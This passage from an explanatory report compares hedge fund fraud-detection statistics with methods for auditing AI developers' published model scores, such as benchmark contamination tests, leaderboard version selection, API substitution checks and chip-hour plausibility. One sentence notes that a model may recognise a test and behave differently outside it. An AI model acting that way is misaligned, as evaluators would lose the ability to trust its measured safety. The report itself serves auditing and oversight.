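Bollen and Pool had two main reasons to suspect managers. The break disappeared in the three months before an audit, when a false price would be riskier. It also disappeared when they measured returns over two-month periods, as it would if managers reversed their overstatements soon after making them.

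Later researchers found innocent causes. Jorion and Schwarz, in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, pointed out that performance fees alone can create a break at zero. A manager who takes 20 percent of profits turns a gain of 1 percent into 0.8 percent, but leaves a loss of 1 percent as it is. This moves all gains closer to zero, so returns just above zero become 25 percent more crowded (1/0.8 = 1.25), while those just below don't change. When they removed the effect of fees, the break disappeared for funds that bet on and against shares, but only shrank for funds with less liquid assets.

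Dividends can have a similar effect. *Discontinuities in Returns* (Chan, 2021) used confidential regulatory data on 12,412 quarterly returns from Australian pension funds to separate changes in asset prices from income such as dividends and interest. The price changes alone showed no break, though they should have if managers had been inflating valuations. Income caused the break because funds with larger price losses also received more income relative to their size, which lifted many small losses above zero. Chan also found a break in the returns of US-listed shares, even though nobody at a fund sets their closing prices.

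This also weakens Bollen and Pool's evidence from two-month returns. Price movements grow relative to dividends over longer periods, so the break should fade even if nobody is cheating. It is harder to explain why the break disappears before audits, since managers charge fees and collect dividends in those months too. Jylhä's results also suggest that some funds do manipulate their returns. In a study of 9,714 funds, he found a stronger break in young funds, in funds whose investors respond strongly to recent performance, and in months when new money was arriving. In all these cases, managers have more to gain from overstating returns.

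Some managers probably nudge small losses above zero, but many of the 20,000 cases are likely to be innocent. The test can't show which managers are cheating. Jylhä notes that it needs tens of thousands of returns, and a single fund has at most a few hundred.

### December returns

Many managers collect their performance fee at the end of the year. If a manager overvalues a $100 million fund by 1 percent on 31 December, he reports an extra $1 million of profit and, at the usual 20 percent fee, earns $200,000 on it. When the overvaluation disappears in January, the fund must usually regain its earlier peak before he can charge another performance fee, but he keeps the $200,000 if the fund closes before then.

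Vikas Agarwal, Naveen Daniel and Narayan Naik looked for this in a 2007 paper. According to Jylhä, they found that hedge funds earned significantly higher returns in December than in other months, and that the difference was larger for managers whose pay depended more on performance. Share prices often rise in December, which could explain part of the general pattern but doesn't easily explain the link to managers' pay. The December effect is a weak test of a single fund, because ten years of returns contain only ten Decembers.

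### Suspicious patterns and known frauds

A test for fraud is more convincing if the funds that fail it later turn out to be fraudulent. *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) compares the returns of funds that had faced regulatory charges or investor lawsuits with those of other funds. An earlier version of the study had 195 problem funds and 8,575 others.

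The red flags required only a fund's returns and, in some cases, market data. Several came from the tests above, including autocorrelation and the break at zero. Others were signs that someone had made up the numbers, such as too many returns of exactly zero, the same return appearing too often, or an unnatural spread of final digits. The most common flag among problem funds was repeated returns. A person inventing figures may reuse a few without noticing.

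Bollen and Pool used statistics and simulations to decide when a pattern was unusual enough to flag. For example, they flagged a fund for too few losing months if the chance of having so few was less than 10 percent. A fund whose average return and volatility imply losses in 30 percent of months would be expected to have 18 losing months over five years. The chance of 12 or fewer is only about 6 percent, so a fund with 12 or fewer would be flagged.

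Problem funds triggered almost every flag more often than other funds did. Vanderbilt University's *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (2010) reports one of the larger differences. Among funds charged with misreporting, 51 percent had "random returns", compared with 23 percent of funds with clean records. Random returns have no reliable relation to the markets and common strategies that usually explain hedge fund performance.

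Bollen and Pool also combined the flags into a single score. In a digest of the paper, Bilney (2013) reports that almost half of the funds with reporting violations scored higher than 90 percent of the clean funds. A cut-off at that level would catch nearly half of the funds with violations and one in ten of the clean ones. Because clean funds are far more numerous, most of the funds caught would have no violation on record. Bollen suggested that some of those may have been undetected frauds, but a regulator could not assume so. The score might also do worse on new frauds, because Bollen and Pool tested it on the same funds they had used to compare the flags.

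### Do the returns match the strategy?

An allocator can learn more by bringing in what the manager says about the strategy. Markopolos did this when he compared Madoff's returns with a split-strike conversion. Factor regression is the general form of that comparison. It estimates how strongly a fund's returns respond to measurable market movements, called factors:

fund return = α + β₁ × factor 1 + β₂ × factor 2 + … + unexplained part

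The factors might be the returns on large American shares, corporate bonds and oil. Each β measures the fund's exposure to one factor. If the β for shares is 0.5, the fund tends to gain 0.5 percent when shares rise by 1 percent. The α is the average return that the factors can't account for, and investors often take it as a measure of skill.

Suppose a manager says he buys promising American shares and hedges about half of the market risk. His β for shares should be near 0.5, but the allocator runs the regression on five years of returns and gets 0.02. If share prices typically move 4.5 percent a month and the unexplained part of the fund's return typically moves 2 percent, the margin of error on β (one standard error) is about 0.06. The estimate is therefore about eight standard errors below 0.5. The manager may have hedged much more than he admitted, changed strategy or made up the returns.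 The regression can't show which, but it gives the allocator a specific discrepancy to ask him about.

Returns can also show more market exposure than the claimed strategy implies. A manager who claims to make money whether shares rise or fall might have a β of 0.9. His reported returns may be accurate, but his investors are paying hedge fund fees for something close to an index fund.

In 1992, the economist William Sharpe introduced a version that is easier to interpret. The Madoff Case's *The Feeder's Bargain* explains that this version requires the exposures to be positive or zero and to add up to 1. The result is a portfolio anyone could buy, such as 60 percent shares and 40 percent Treasury bills, with returns as close as possible to the fund's. If that portfolio looks nothing like the stated strategy, the allocator has reason to doubt the manager's account.

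Smoothing can distort a regression. With the weights from the earlier example, a fund with a true β of 0.6 would show an exposure of only 0.3 to the current month's share returns. The analyst can correct this by adding the two previous months' share returns as factors. The three estimates should be about 0.3, 0.18 and 0.12, which add up to 0.6. Without this correction, an honest fund with slow valuations could look unrelated to the market it claims to invest in.

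Returns that match no known factors present a more basic difficulty, because investors want such returns from hedge funds. They can buy a share index cheaply, and they pay hedge fund fees hoping for returns that no index provides. In Bollen and Pool's study, nearly a quarter of the funds with clean records had returns that matched no known factors. A poor match is therefore most informative when the manager has described a strategy that should match well.

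### Funds that nobody hears about

A record can mislead investors even if every return in it is true. Suppose a firm starts eight small funds with its own money, and none of the managers has any skill. Each fund has a 50 percent chance of beating the market in any year. The chance that a particular fund beats it three years in a row is one in eight, but the chance that at least one of the eight does is about 66 percent (1 − (7/8)⁸). The firm can then close the other funds and offer investors one that has beaten the market every year.

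This practice is called incubation. It becomes more misleading if a database also adds the winner's past returns when the fund joins, which is known as backfill. Anyone who later uses the database sees three good years and no trace of the other seven funds. None of the tests described so far would detect this, because the fund really earned the returns. Its bias ratio would be normal and its exposures would match its strategy.

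Researchers can reduce the problem by discarding returns from before a fund joined the database. Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov (2006), in *Do Hot Hands Persist Among Hedge Fund Managers?*, deleted all backfilled returns before testing whether good performance lasts. An allocator can do the same for a single fund by asking the database company when the fund began reporting. The allocator should also ask the firm to list every fund it has ever opened, and check the answer with the firm's administrator and past employees.

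Failed funds also distort the benchmark allocators use to judge other funds, because a database that leaves out closed funds overstates the average return. *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead* (Liang, 2000) estimated this error, called survivorship bias, at more than 2 percent a year. Earlier studies had disagreed, partly because some databases contained far fewer closed funds than others and the main providers only began covering closed funds in 1994.

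Managers sometimes change the reported returns of a fund that is still open. Van Dyk and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Andrew Patton and others, which found that just under half of hedge fund managers had modified their data, sometimes downwards. Some revisions may correct honest mistakes, but an allocator who saves a copy of a fund's returns every month can see which figures have changed and ask why.

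### Forged records and Renaissance's Medallion fund

A forger who knows the tests can pass them. He could use a computer to generate a ten-year record in a few seconds by drawing random monthly returns with a realistic average and volatility, then adding half of each month's return on a share index. The record would have hardly any autocorrelation, a natural number of small losses, believable final digits and a β of about 0.5.

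But a realistic record includes bad months, which forgers often want to avoid. Fairfield Sentry lost money in only 10 of the 215 months that van Dyk and colleagues examined. If Madoff had reported ordinary losses to pass statistical tests, he would have attracted less money, and more clients might have withdrawn theirs after a bad year. Bilney thought the flags would stay useful for this reason, even though managers may adapt to them. A forger content to report good rather than extraordinary returns could still avoid detection.

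The tests can also cast suspicion on a manager whose extraordinary results are real. Renaissance Technologies, whose staff had doubted Madoff's trades, runs the Medallion fund. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reported in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that Medallion gained an average of 66 percent a year before fees, and 39 percent after fees, from 1988 to 2018. Fairfield Sentry reported average returns from Madoff of only about 11 percent a year from 1990 to 2007. Medallion's managers also disclose very little about how they trade, and its returns have had little connection with the stock market. An investor who rejected every record that looked too good to be true would have rejected both Madoff and Medallion.

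The better evidence that Medallion's profits were real comes from outside its reported returns. By 2005, Renaissance had paid out the fund's outside investors and kept it almost entirely for employees. A Ponzi scheme could not have survived paying out those investors. In 2014, a US Senate subcommittee investigating Renaissance's taxes also examined trading that the firm had done for Medallion through accounts at Barclays and Deutsche Bank. The banks had their own records of this trading, whereas the trades Madoff claimed left no such records.

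Returns-based forensics is therefore most useful for choosing which funds to investigate and what to ask their managers. It works because funds report the same kind of number every month for years, and because markets provide comparison figures that managers don't control. AI developers usually publish only a few scores for each new model, and often change the benchmarks or testing conditions between models. An assessor can't calculate a meaningful autocorrelation or bias ratio from these scores, so the tests don't transfer in their present form. The broader idea behind factor regression is to work out what a firm's stated method should produce and compare that with the reported result. An assessor could try this with a single published score.

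## Statistical and plausibility tests on published model scores

An allocator has to work with the returns a fund reported, because nobody can make the fund live through last March again. An AI assessor who doubts a published score can often run the model on the same questions, or on new ones, as many times as the budget allows. Most useful tests of model scores therefore combine a developer's number with measurements that outsiders make themselves. These are the nearest counterparts to the fund tests:

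| Fund test | Nearest counterpart for AI models | What an assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one month's return and the next | None | A long series of scores on one test |
| Too few small losses | Results bunched just below a danger threshold | Thousands of results |
| Repeated returns and odd final digits | Scores that are impossible for the number of questions | The number of questions and runs |
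| Failed funds missing from the record | Unreported versions of a model | A list of every version tested |
| Saved copies of past returns | Saved answers that reveal a change in the model | Earlier answers from the same model |
| Returns compared with the stated strategy | Training claims compared with what the chips can do | The size of the model, the amount of training data and the chip-hours |

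Some developers promise stronger safeguards once a model passes a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer whose model is near the threshold has a reason to report a result just below it, much as a fund manager has a reason to report a small loss as a small gain. But developers have published far too few of these results to test whether they cluster just below the thresholds.

Simple arithmetic can show whether a published score is possible. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 tasks, so scores from a single run move in steps of 0.2 points. OpenAI stopped using the test in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its explanation of the decision, reports that accuracy had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months. Neither figure is possible for one run on 500 tasks, since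 74.9 percent of 500 is 374.5 and 80.9 percent is 404.5. The explanation is probably innocent, because developers often average several runs or leave out tasks that won't run on their machines. Still, the mismatch gives an assessor reason to ask how many runs there were and which tasks, if any, were left out.

### The best of 27 attempts

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, using a method like the one for rating chess players. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected samples of these contests between January and March 2025 and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions at once. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. A company could publish the score of its best version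 and withdraw the rest, just as a fund firm can incubate several funds privately and market only the one with the best returns.

Choosing the highest-scoring version raises the published score even if all 27 versions are equally good. Each measured score includes some noise because the site collects a limited number of votes. One version has a 97.72 percent chance of scoring less than two standard deviations above its true level, but the chance that all 27 do so is only about 54 percent (0.9772^27). In nearly half of trials, the winner scores more than two standard deviations above its true level, and its average excess is almost exactly two standard deviations.

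Singh and colleagues tested how large the noise is by entering two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, one standard deviation is about 10 points. The best of 27 equal versions would then gain about 20 points from luck, slightly more than the 17-point gap between the two copies.

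Versions usually differ, so a developer that tests 27 of them also gains by finding one that people really prefer. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The typical gain is harder to estimate because the paper gives inconsistent results for its simulations: about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but this doesn't weaken the argument that picking the highest of several noisy scores creates a bias, because that follows from arithmetic.

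Luck doesn't carry over to a new test, so an assessor can look for this bias by measuring the released model again. One retest is weak evidence. If the old and new scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of their difference is about 14, and chance alone would produce a drop of 20 points or more about 8 percent of the time. Retesting ten different models from the same developer is much more informative, because an average drop of 20 points would be about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. But that average wouldn't show which of the ten scores had benefited most from luck.

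Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The site's operators can enforce this because they run the contests and know who entered what. When a developer runs a test on its own computers, no outsider counts the attempts. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would prefer the lowest score, and the lowest of 27 would on average fall two standard deviations below the true level.

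Private testing also gives a company the questions that the site's users ask, so a high score can reflect training for that particular test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test designed to resemble the Arena, but brought limited benefits on other tasks.

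### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Fund returns have no close equivalent, because a manager can't study next month's prices in advance. Training on much of the internet may expose a model to a public test many times, even if the developer never intended it.

The simplest check is to write new questions. Suppose a developer reports 90 percent on a public test of 500 questions, and an assessor writes another 500 of the same kind, on which the model scores 80 percent. The difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 10. The new questions might be harder, which the assessor can check by giving both sets to other models, ideally including one whose training ended before the test was published. If that model also drops by 10 points, the new questions are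 harder. If it drops by only one, the first model was probably trained on the public questions.

This check needs only an ordinary account, but good questions take a lot of work to write, and submitting them through the developer's service reveals them to the developer. So researchers have looked for traces of contamination in models' responses to the old questions.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) proposes a test based on the order of questions in a test file, which is often arbitrary. A model that never saw the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, whereas a model that memorised the file often will. An assessor can compare the published order with 999 random shuffles. With a clean model, the published order has only a one in 1,000 chance of being more probable than every shuffle.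 The test detected contamination in files of only 1,000 questions that appeared a few times in the training data. When applied to four public models, it found little sign of widespread contamination. However, the test requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which developers of closed models often withhold. A developer could also defeat it by shuffling the file before training.

Later methods don't rely on the order. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading ones on 25 models and got the right answer in only 201 of 335 cases. In one experiment, they used models with public training data and small samples of text, half of which the models had trained on:

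| Method | How it works | Correct verdicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the probabilities the model assigns to the suspect text and to similar text it has never seen | 28 of 32 | Mistakes other differences between the two sets for contamination |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Makes the same comparison, but with unseen text written by another model | 12 of 32 | Needs far more text than most tests contain |
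| CoDeC | Adds an example from the same set and checks whether the model becomes less confident | 16 of 32 | Called every set contaminated |

The best method did worse in more realistic conditions. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data they could check. The method wrongly indicated that all three had trained on parts of two well-known benchmarks, probably because those parts differed in style or difficulty from the parts used for comparison. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, and all six errors were false positives. The researchers concluded that statistical tests can't yet replace reliable records of where training data came from.

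A negative result can be just as misleading. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how much contamination a test could miss:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. The formula assumes a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection. With 500 questions and an e of 0.5, the smallest detectable share is about 22 percent. If a model could answer 60 percent of the questions without memorisation, memorising a random 22 percent of them would raise its score by about 9 points. An assessor might well miss an increase of that size and report "no evidence of contamination".

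That calculation is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose sample sizes, it failed in all nine experiments that passed their validity checks. They also found that training on reworded questions left a weaker trace than training on exact copies, so a developer that paraphrased a test would be harder to catch.

Flaws in a test can expose contamination. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, about 27.6 percent of the total, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had flaws that caused correct solutions to be rejected. These flawed tasks make up at least 16 percent of the whole test, so a programmer who solved every task properly but had never seen the expected answers would struggle to score much above 84 percent. A model that scored 95 percent would have to pass many of the faulty checks, which would suggest that it had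 seen the expected answers. Like the impossible contract values at Infinity Q, such a score would be suspicious because it was better than the rules should allow.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but after a detailed audit it estimated that about 30 percent of that test's tasks were broken too. An assessor should therefore examine a test's questions before drawing conclusions from a gap between two models' scores.

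### Whether it is still the same model

A score applies to one version of a model, but customers may be using another. Most businesses reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it questions. They see the model's name and its answers, but the company running it could replace it with a cheaper version without telling them.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested for this by comparing an API's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Even an unchanged model gives varied answers, so they checked whether answers within each set matched one another, word fragment by word fragment, more often than they matched answers from the other set. If so, the models probably differ. With 25 questions and about 10 answers to each, the test typically caught 77 percent of altered models, including ones compressed to make them cheaper to run,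 at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

The researchers then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the version Meta had released. If all 31 had been faithful copies, one or two false alarms would have been normal.

A dishonest company could make detection harder by sending only some questions to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. An assessor runs the genuine model and measures how improbable each answer is under that model. Honest companies choose different settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, so the test first adjusts for that shift and then counts the answers that remain very improbable. With 200 questions, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 percent of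 the time. When a substitute wrote 10 percent of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three cases, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model.

These results assume that the company doesn't recognise the assessor. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that a company could spot familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the same problem and proposes a test designed to resist it. But when TokenRhythm adapted that test to allow for legitimate differences in settings, the adapted version detected none of the cases in which a substitute wrote 10 percent of the answers.

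All of these methods work best when the assessor has a copy of the genuine model, but only the developer has a copy of a closed one. The assessor can still find out whether the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts that leave a model almost evenly split between two first words. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but these prompts sometimes produce one word and sometimes the other. After even a slight change to the weights, the model usually produces only one of them.

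In controlled experiments, the method ranked a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days, using up to five such prompts, each sent three times a day. They detected lasting changes in eight services. One company's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents a year per service. But the method didn't work on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see its first word.

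Some APIs also return the probabilities of possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that asking these APIs for a single word can reveal even one step of extra training.

An assessor could use these methods to keep a developer from citing one safety test for several different models. The assessor would save the model's answers on the day of the test and later compare them with answers from an ordinary customer's account. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and a detected change could trigger that. The change would show that the old result no longer described the model, but not whether the new model was more dangerous.

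### Counting chip-hours

Markopolos showed that Madoff's strategy needed more options than existed. An assessor can similarly check whether a developer's chips could have done the training it describes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough detail about its V3 model in December 2024 to allow this check.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has 671 billion weights, or parameters, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The total is therefore:

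6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 calculations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage. Dividing the number of calculations by the chip-hours, and then by 3,600 seconds per hour, gives about 340 trillion calculations a second for each chip. The research group Epoch AI puts the chip's peak at about 1,500 trillion a second for the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek partly used. The reported figure therefore implies that each chip ran at about 23 percent of its peak speed, which is plausible because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If DeepSeek had claimed 300,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to run at twice its peak speed.

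*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, reports a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the first report. The match makes a careless mistake unlikely, but both figures came from DeepSeek. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a more independent comparison. Its general formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million for all stages of training.

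The check tests only the ratio between the work and the hours. If DeepSeek had really used 30 trillion tokens and 5.4 million chip-hours, it could have halved both figures and still passed. Anyone can count the parameters because DeepSeek released the weights, but outsiders have to rely on the company for the number of tokens. With a closed model, they usually can't count the parameters either.

The check also does not support the popular belief that DeepSeek built its model for under $6 million. The report's figure of $5.576 million covers only chip rental for the final training and explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. It also omits salaries and the cost of obtaining data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 22.6 and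 12.3 percent at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share fell in that range, its research computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

The work around a final training run can also be expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an unusually open model, describes testing four values of one setting for a later stage of training, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Those tests used about 37,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

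### Results that anyone can check

Developers can sometimes prove a claim about a model's ability without revealing anything about the model. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. They could do so without seeing the weights or training data and without trusting OpenAI, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

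Such a result also avoids most of the problems with scores. If OpenAI tried 27 versions of the model and 26 failed, the proof from the last one is still correct. The model can't have copied a published solution, because there wasn't one. A fund manager has nothing as convincing to show an allocator, since even a real profit may have come from luck.

Readers can't tell from the proof how many attempts OpenAI made, how much the computing cost, how much people helped, or whether a model sold to the public could do the same. A hospital that wants a model to read scans every day needs to know how often it fails, and one impressive success is little help in estimating that.

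Checkable results can disprove a safety claim more easily than they can prove it. If a developer says its model can't explain how to make a certain poison, one correct explanation from the model disproves the claim, but no single answer can prove it. If an assessor draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and gets no dangerous replies, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. For a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, that allows up to 30,000 dangerous replies a day. People who want to cause harm also choose their prompts carefully, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

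The tests used on funds partly transfer to AI capability claims. AI developers don't publish the long, comparable series that the tests need, but assessors can produce comparable numbers by running the model themselves. A result such as the Erdős disproof is also stronger evidence than any pattern in a fund's returns. Contamination is the weakest area, since even the better tests for it often flag clean models or miss contaminated ones.

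Asking new questions can show whether a developer trained its model to refuse only the published ones, and comparing new answers with saved ones can show whether the model has changed since its last safety test. But neither test can establish that a model is safe, because it may still give a dangerous reply to a prompt that nobody has tried.

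## How well red flags predict trouble

When allocators can't tell from a firm's results whether to trust it, they look for red flags in the firm itself. A red flag is an observable feature, such as an obscure auditor or a past fine, that is more common among fraudulent or failing firms than among sound ones. Madoff's fund had many, but warning signs are easy to find once a fraud has come to light. To show that a red flag predicts trouble, someone has to record it in advance, at both honest and dishonest firms, and then see which ones fail.

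Anyone using red flags to predict the next collapse has to count the honest funds that also show them, even though an explanation of Madoff's collapse can leave those funds out. In *Trust and Delegation*, Brown and colleagues report that 37 percent of the funds did not use one of the four largest accounting firms. Few of those funds can have been Ponzi schemes, so an allocator who treated a small auditor as proof of fraud would nearly always have been wrong.

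### The filings of 2006

In December 2004 the SEC adopted a rule requiring many more hedge fund managers to register as investment advisers by 1 February 2006. Each had to file Form ADV, a 35-page public form covering the firm's owners, business relationships and past legal trouble. A federal court struck down the rule on 23 June 2006, and some managers then withdrew their registration. For a few months, though, researchers could collect the same facts about a large part of the industry.

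In *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues matched the forms with a commercial database and found 2,299 funds in both. They called 368 of these "problem" funds because the manager had reported past legal or regulatory trouble, which could be anything from a civil lawsuit to a felony conviction. The problem funds differed from the others in many ways:

| Feature | Problem funds | Other funds |
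|---|---|---|
| Manager is related to a broker-dealer | 73.1% | 23.7% |
| Manager is related to a bank | 40.5% | 9.8% |
| Firm arranges trades between brokerage customers and advisory clients | 30.7% | 2.3% |
| Firm or related people may trade the same securities as clients | 84.8% | 69.3% |
| Fund borrows from its broker to invest | 35% | 49% |
| Average monthly return | 0.77% | 0.91% |

Conflicts of interest may have led some of these managers into wrongdoing. But as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, visible conflicts may also attract more lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. The form also covered trouble at related advisory firms, so a manager that belonged to a large banking group had more firms to report on. Because the trouble had already happened, the table can't show whether any of these features predicts trouble.

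### Combining the facts into one number

In *Estimating Operational Risk for Hedge Funds* (2008), Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues used the filings to build the ω-score (omega score), a single measure of operational risk. To score funds that had never filed the form, they needed a substitute based on facts in commercial databases.

They found one with canonical correlation, a method that looks for the strongest link between two groups of facts about the same funds. One group came from the forms and covered conflicts of interest and ownership. The other came from the database and included recent returns, volatility, age, size and fees. The method gives every fact a weight and adds up each group:

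form total = b₁ × related bank + b₂ × related broker + …

database total = a₁ × recent return + a₂ × performance fee + …

A computer calculates all the weights together to maximize the correlation between the two totals. The database total is the ω-score, and a higher score indicates more operational risk.

The highest correlation the computer could find between the two totals was 0.42, so each accounts for only about 18 percent (0.42 squared) of the variation in the other. The score is therefore a rough substitute for the form.

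In the database, a high performance fee was by far the strongest sign of low risk, with a correlation of −0.88 with the risk score. This may be because managers with bad histories have to charge less to attract investors. Funds also tended to have lower scores if they had higher or more volatile returns, borrowed from a broker, or held the manager's own money. On the form, signs of higher risk included a related bank, insurer or commodities broker, and an owner with at least 75 percent of the firm.

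The result for borrowing goes against the common view that more debt means more danger. The researchers suggested this is because lenders check a fund's operations and lend less to managers they distrust. A result that is harder to explain is that receiving research from the brokers a manager trades through counts in the ω-score as a strong sign of low risk, even though it is a conflict of interest and was more common among managers of problem funds. This can happen because the method's weights are set to link the two groups of facts, not to separate problem funds from the rest.

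### What the score predicted

Brown and colleagues calculated scores for each year from 1994 to 2005 and compared them with the funds' returns. A fund with a score one point higher earned about 0.92 percentage points less a year on average, after adjusting for investment style and market exposure. The relationship was negative in ten of the twelve years but statistically significant in only five of them.

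To study failure, they used a Cox model, which medical researchers use to estimate how a treatment affects survival:

failure rate = rate for a baseline fund × e^(β × ω-score + γ × age)

Among 9,180 funds, excluding funds of funds, β was about 0.178, so each extra point in a fund's score raised the failure rate by about 20 percent (e^0.178 ≈ 1.2). A fund with a 10 percent chance of failing in the next year would have about a 12 percent chance if its score were one point higher. The effect was clear for funds that bet on and against shares and for those investing in emerging markets, but not for funds of funds or those betting on global economic trends.

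In the published version, Brown and colleagues concluded that operational risk explained failure better than financial risk. But investors could not have used this score for most of the period, because its weights came from filings made in 2006. The researchers had also chosen several of the database facts because earlier studies linked them to fund failure, so they were likely to find some relationship. A fund can also fail without misconduct. The paper cites the consultancy Capco's estimate that operational problems cause only half of hedge fund failures.

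In a stronger test, reported in *Trust and Delegation*, Brown and colleagues built a new ω-score from the 444 due diligence reports and followed the funds after the date of each report. Using one of the four largest auditors was the strongest sign of low risk, followed by leaving all pricing to outsiders. Keeping the accounts in-house and misstating facts to the investigators were signs of high risk. Funds with higher scores were more likely to close and performed worse after the report.

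For some funds in this study, the researchers knew only when the fund stopped reporting returns to a database, and they counted that as its death. Successful funds sometimes stop reporting too, because they don't want new investors. The weights also changed considerably between the two versions. Larger funds had slightly higher risk scores in the first and much lower ones in the second, so an allocator can't assume that weights calculated from one group of funds will suit another.

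### Investors who kept chasing returns

A good warning helps only if people act on it. The 2006 study found that problem funds had less debt on average than other funds, even after excluding funds of funds, which borrow less. Lenders had apparently recognised the risk before the forms became public. But investors put just as much new money into funds with high operational risk as into equally successful funds with low risk. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether these investors didn't know about the risk or didn't care.

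The due diligence reports are better evidence on this question, because at least one investor had ordered each report and could read it. New money still followed past returns, regardless of the operational risk score. After the reports, these funds attracted more new money than similar funds, although every report had found some red flag. This doesn't prove that investors ignored warnings they had read, because the investor who ordered a report might have stayed away while others who hadn't read it invested.

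Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund firm that collapsed in September 2006, apparently never filed the form in February, although the rule applied to it. Brown and colleagues thought investors should have learned a great deal from this. But when they searched for filings that spring, they also found none from about 100 other American managers that seemed large enough to need one. Some had a valid exemption, and others may have expected the court to strike down the rule. Knowing that Amaranth later collapsed makes its missing form look far more ominous.

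### Predicting fraud

Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, tested whether Form ADV filings could predict fraud by investment managers of all kinds. Past violations, conflicts of interest and how closely anyone monitored the firm all helped predict it. An investor who avoided the 5 percent of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29 percent of the fraud cases and more than 40 percent of the money lost.

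Models often do worse on new cases than on those used to build them. Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) therefore tested the original model on frauds that came to light after its publication, and it still had significant predictive power. They also found that fraud by rogue employees was easier to predict than fraud involving the whole firm. Both studies could count only discovered frauds. If the SEC looks harder at firms with past violations, it will find more of their frauds, and past violations will seem to predict fraud better than they do.

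An allocator also needs to know how many of the flagged firms are honest. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 firms are fraudulent and that the model flags the riskiest 50. If it catches 29 percent of the frauds, the result, rounded to whole firms, looks like this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 943 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

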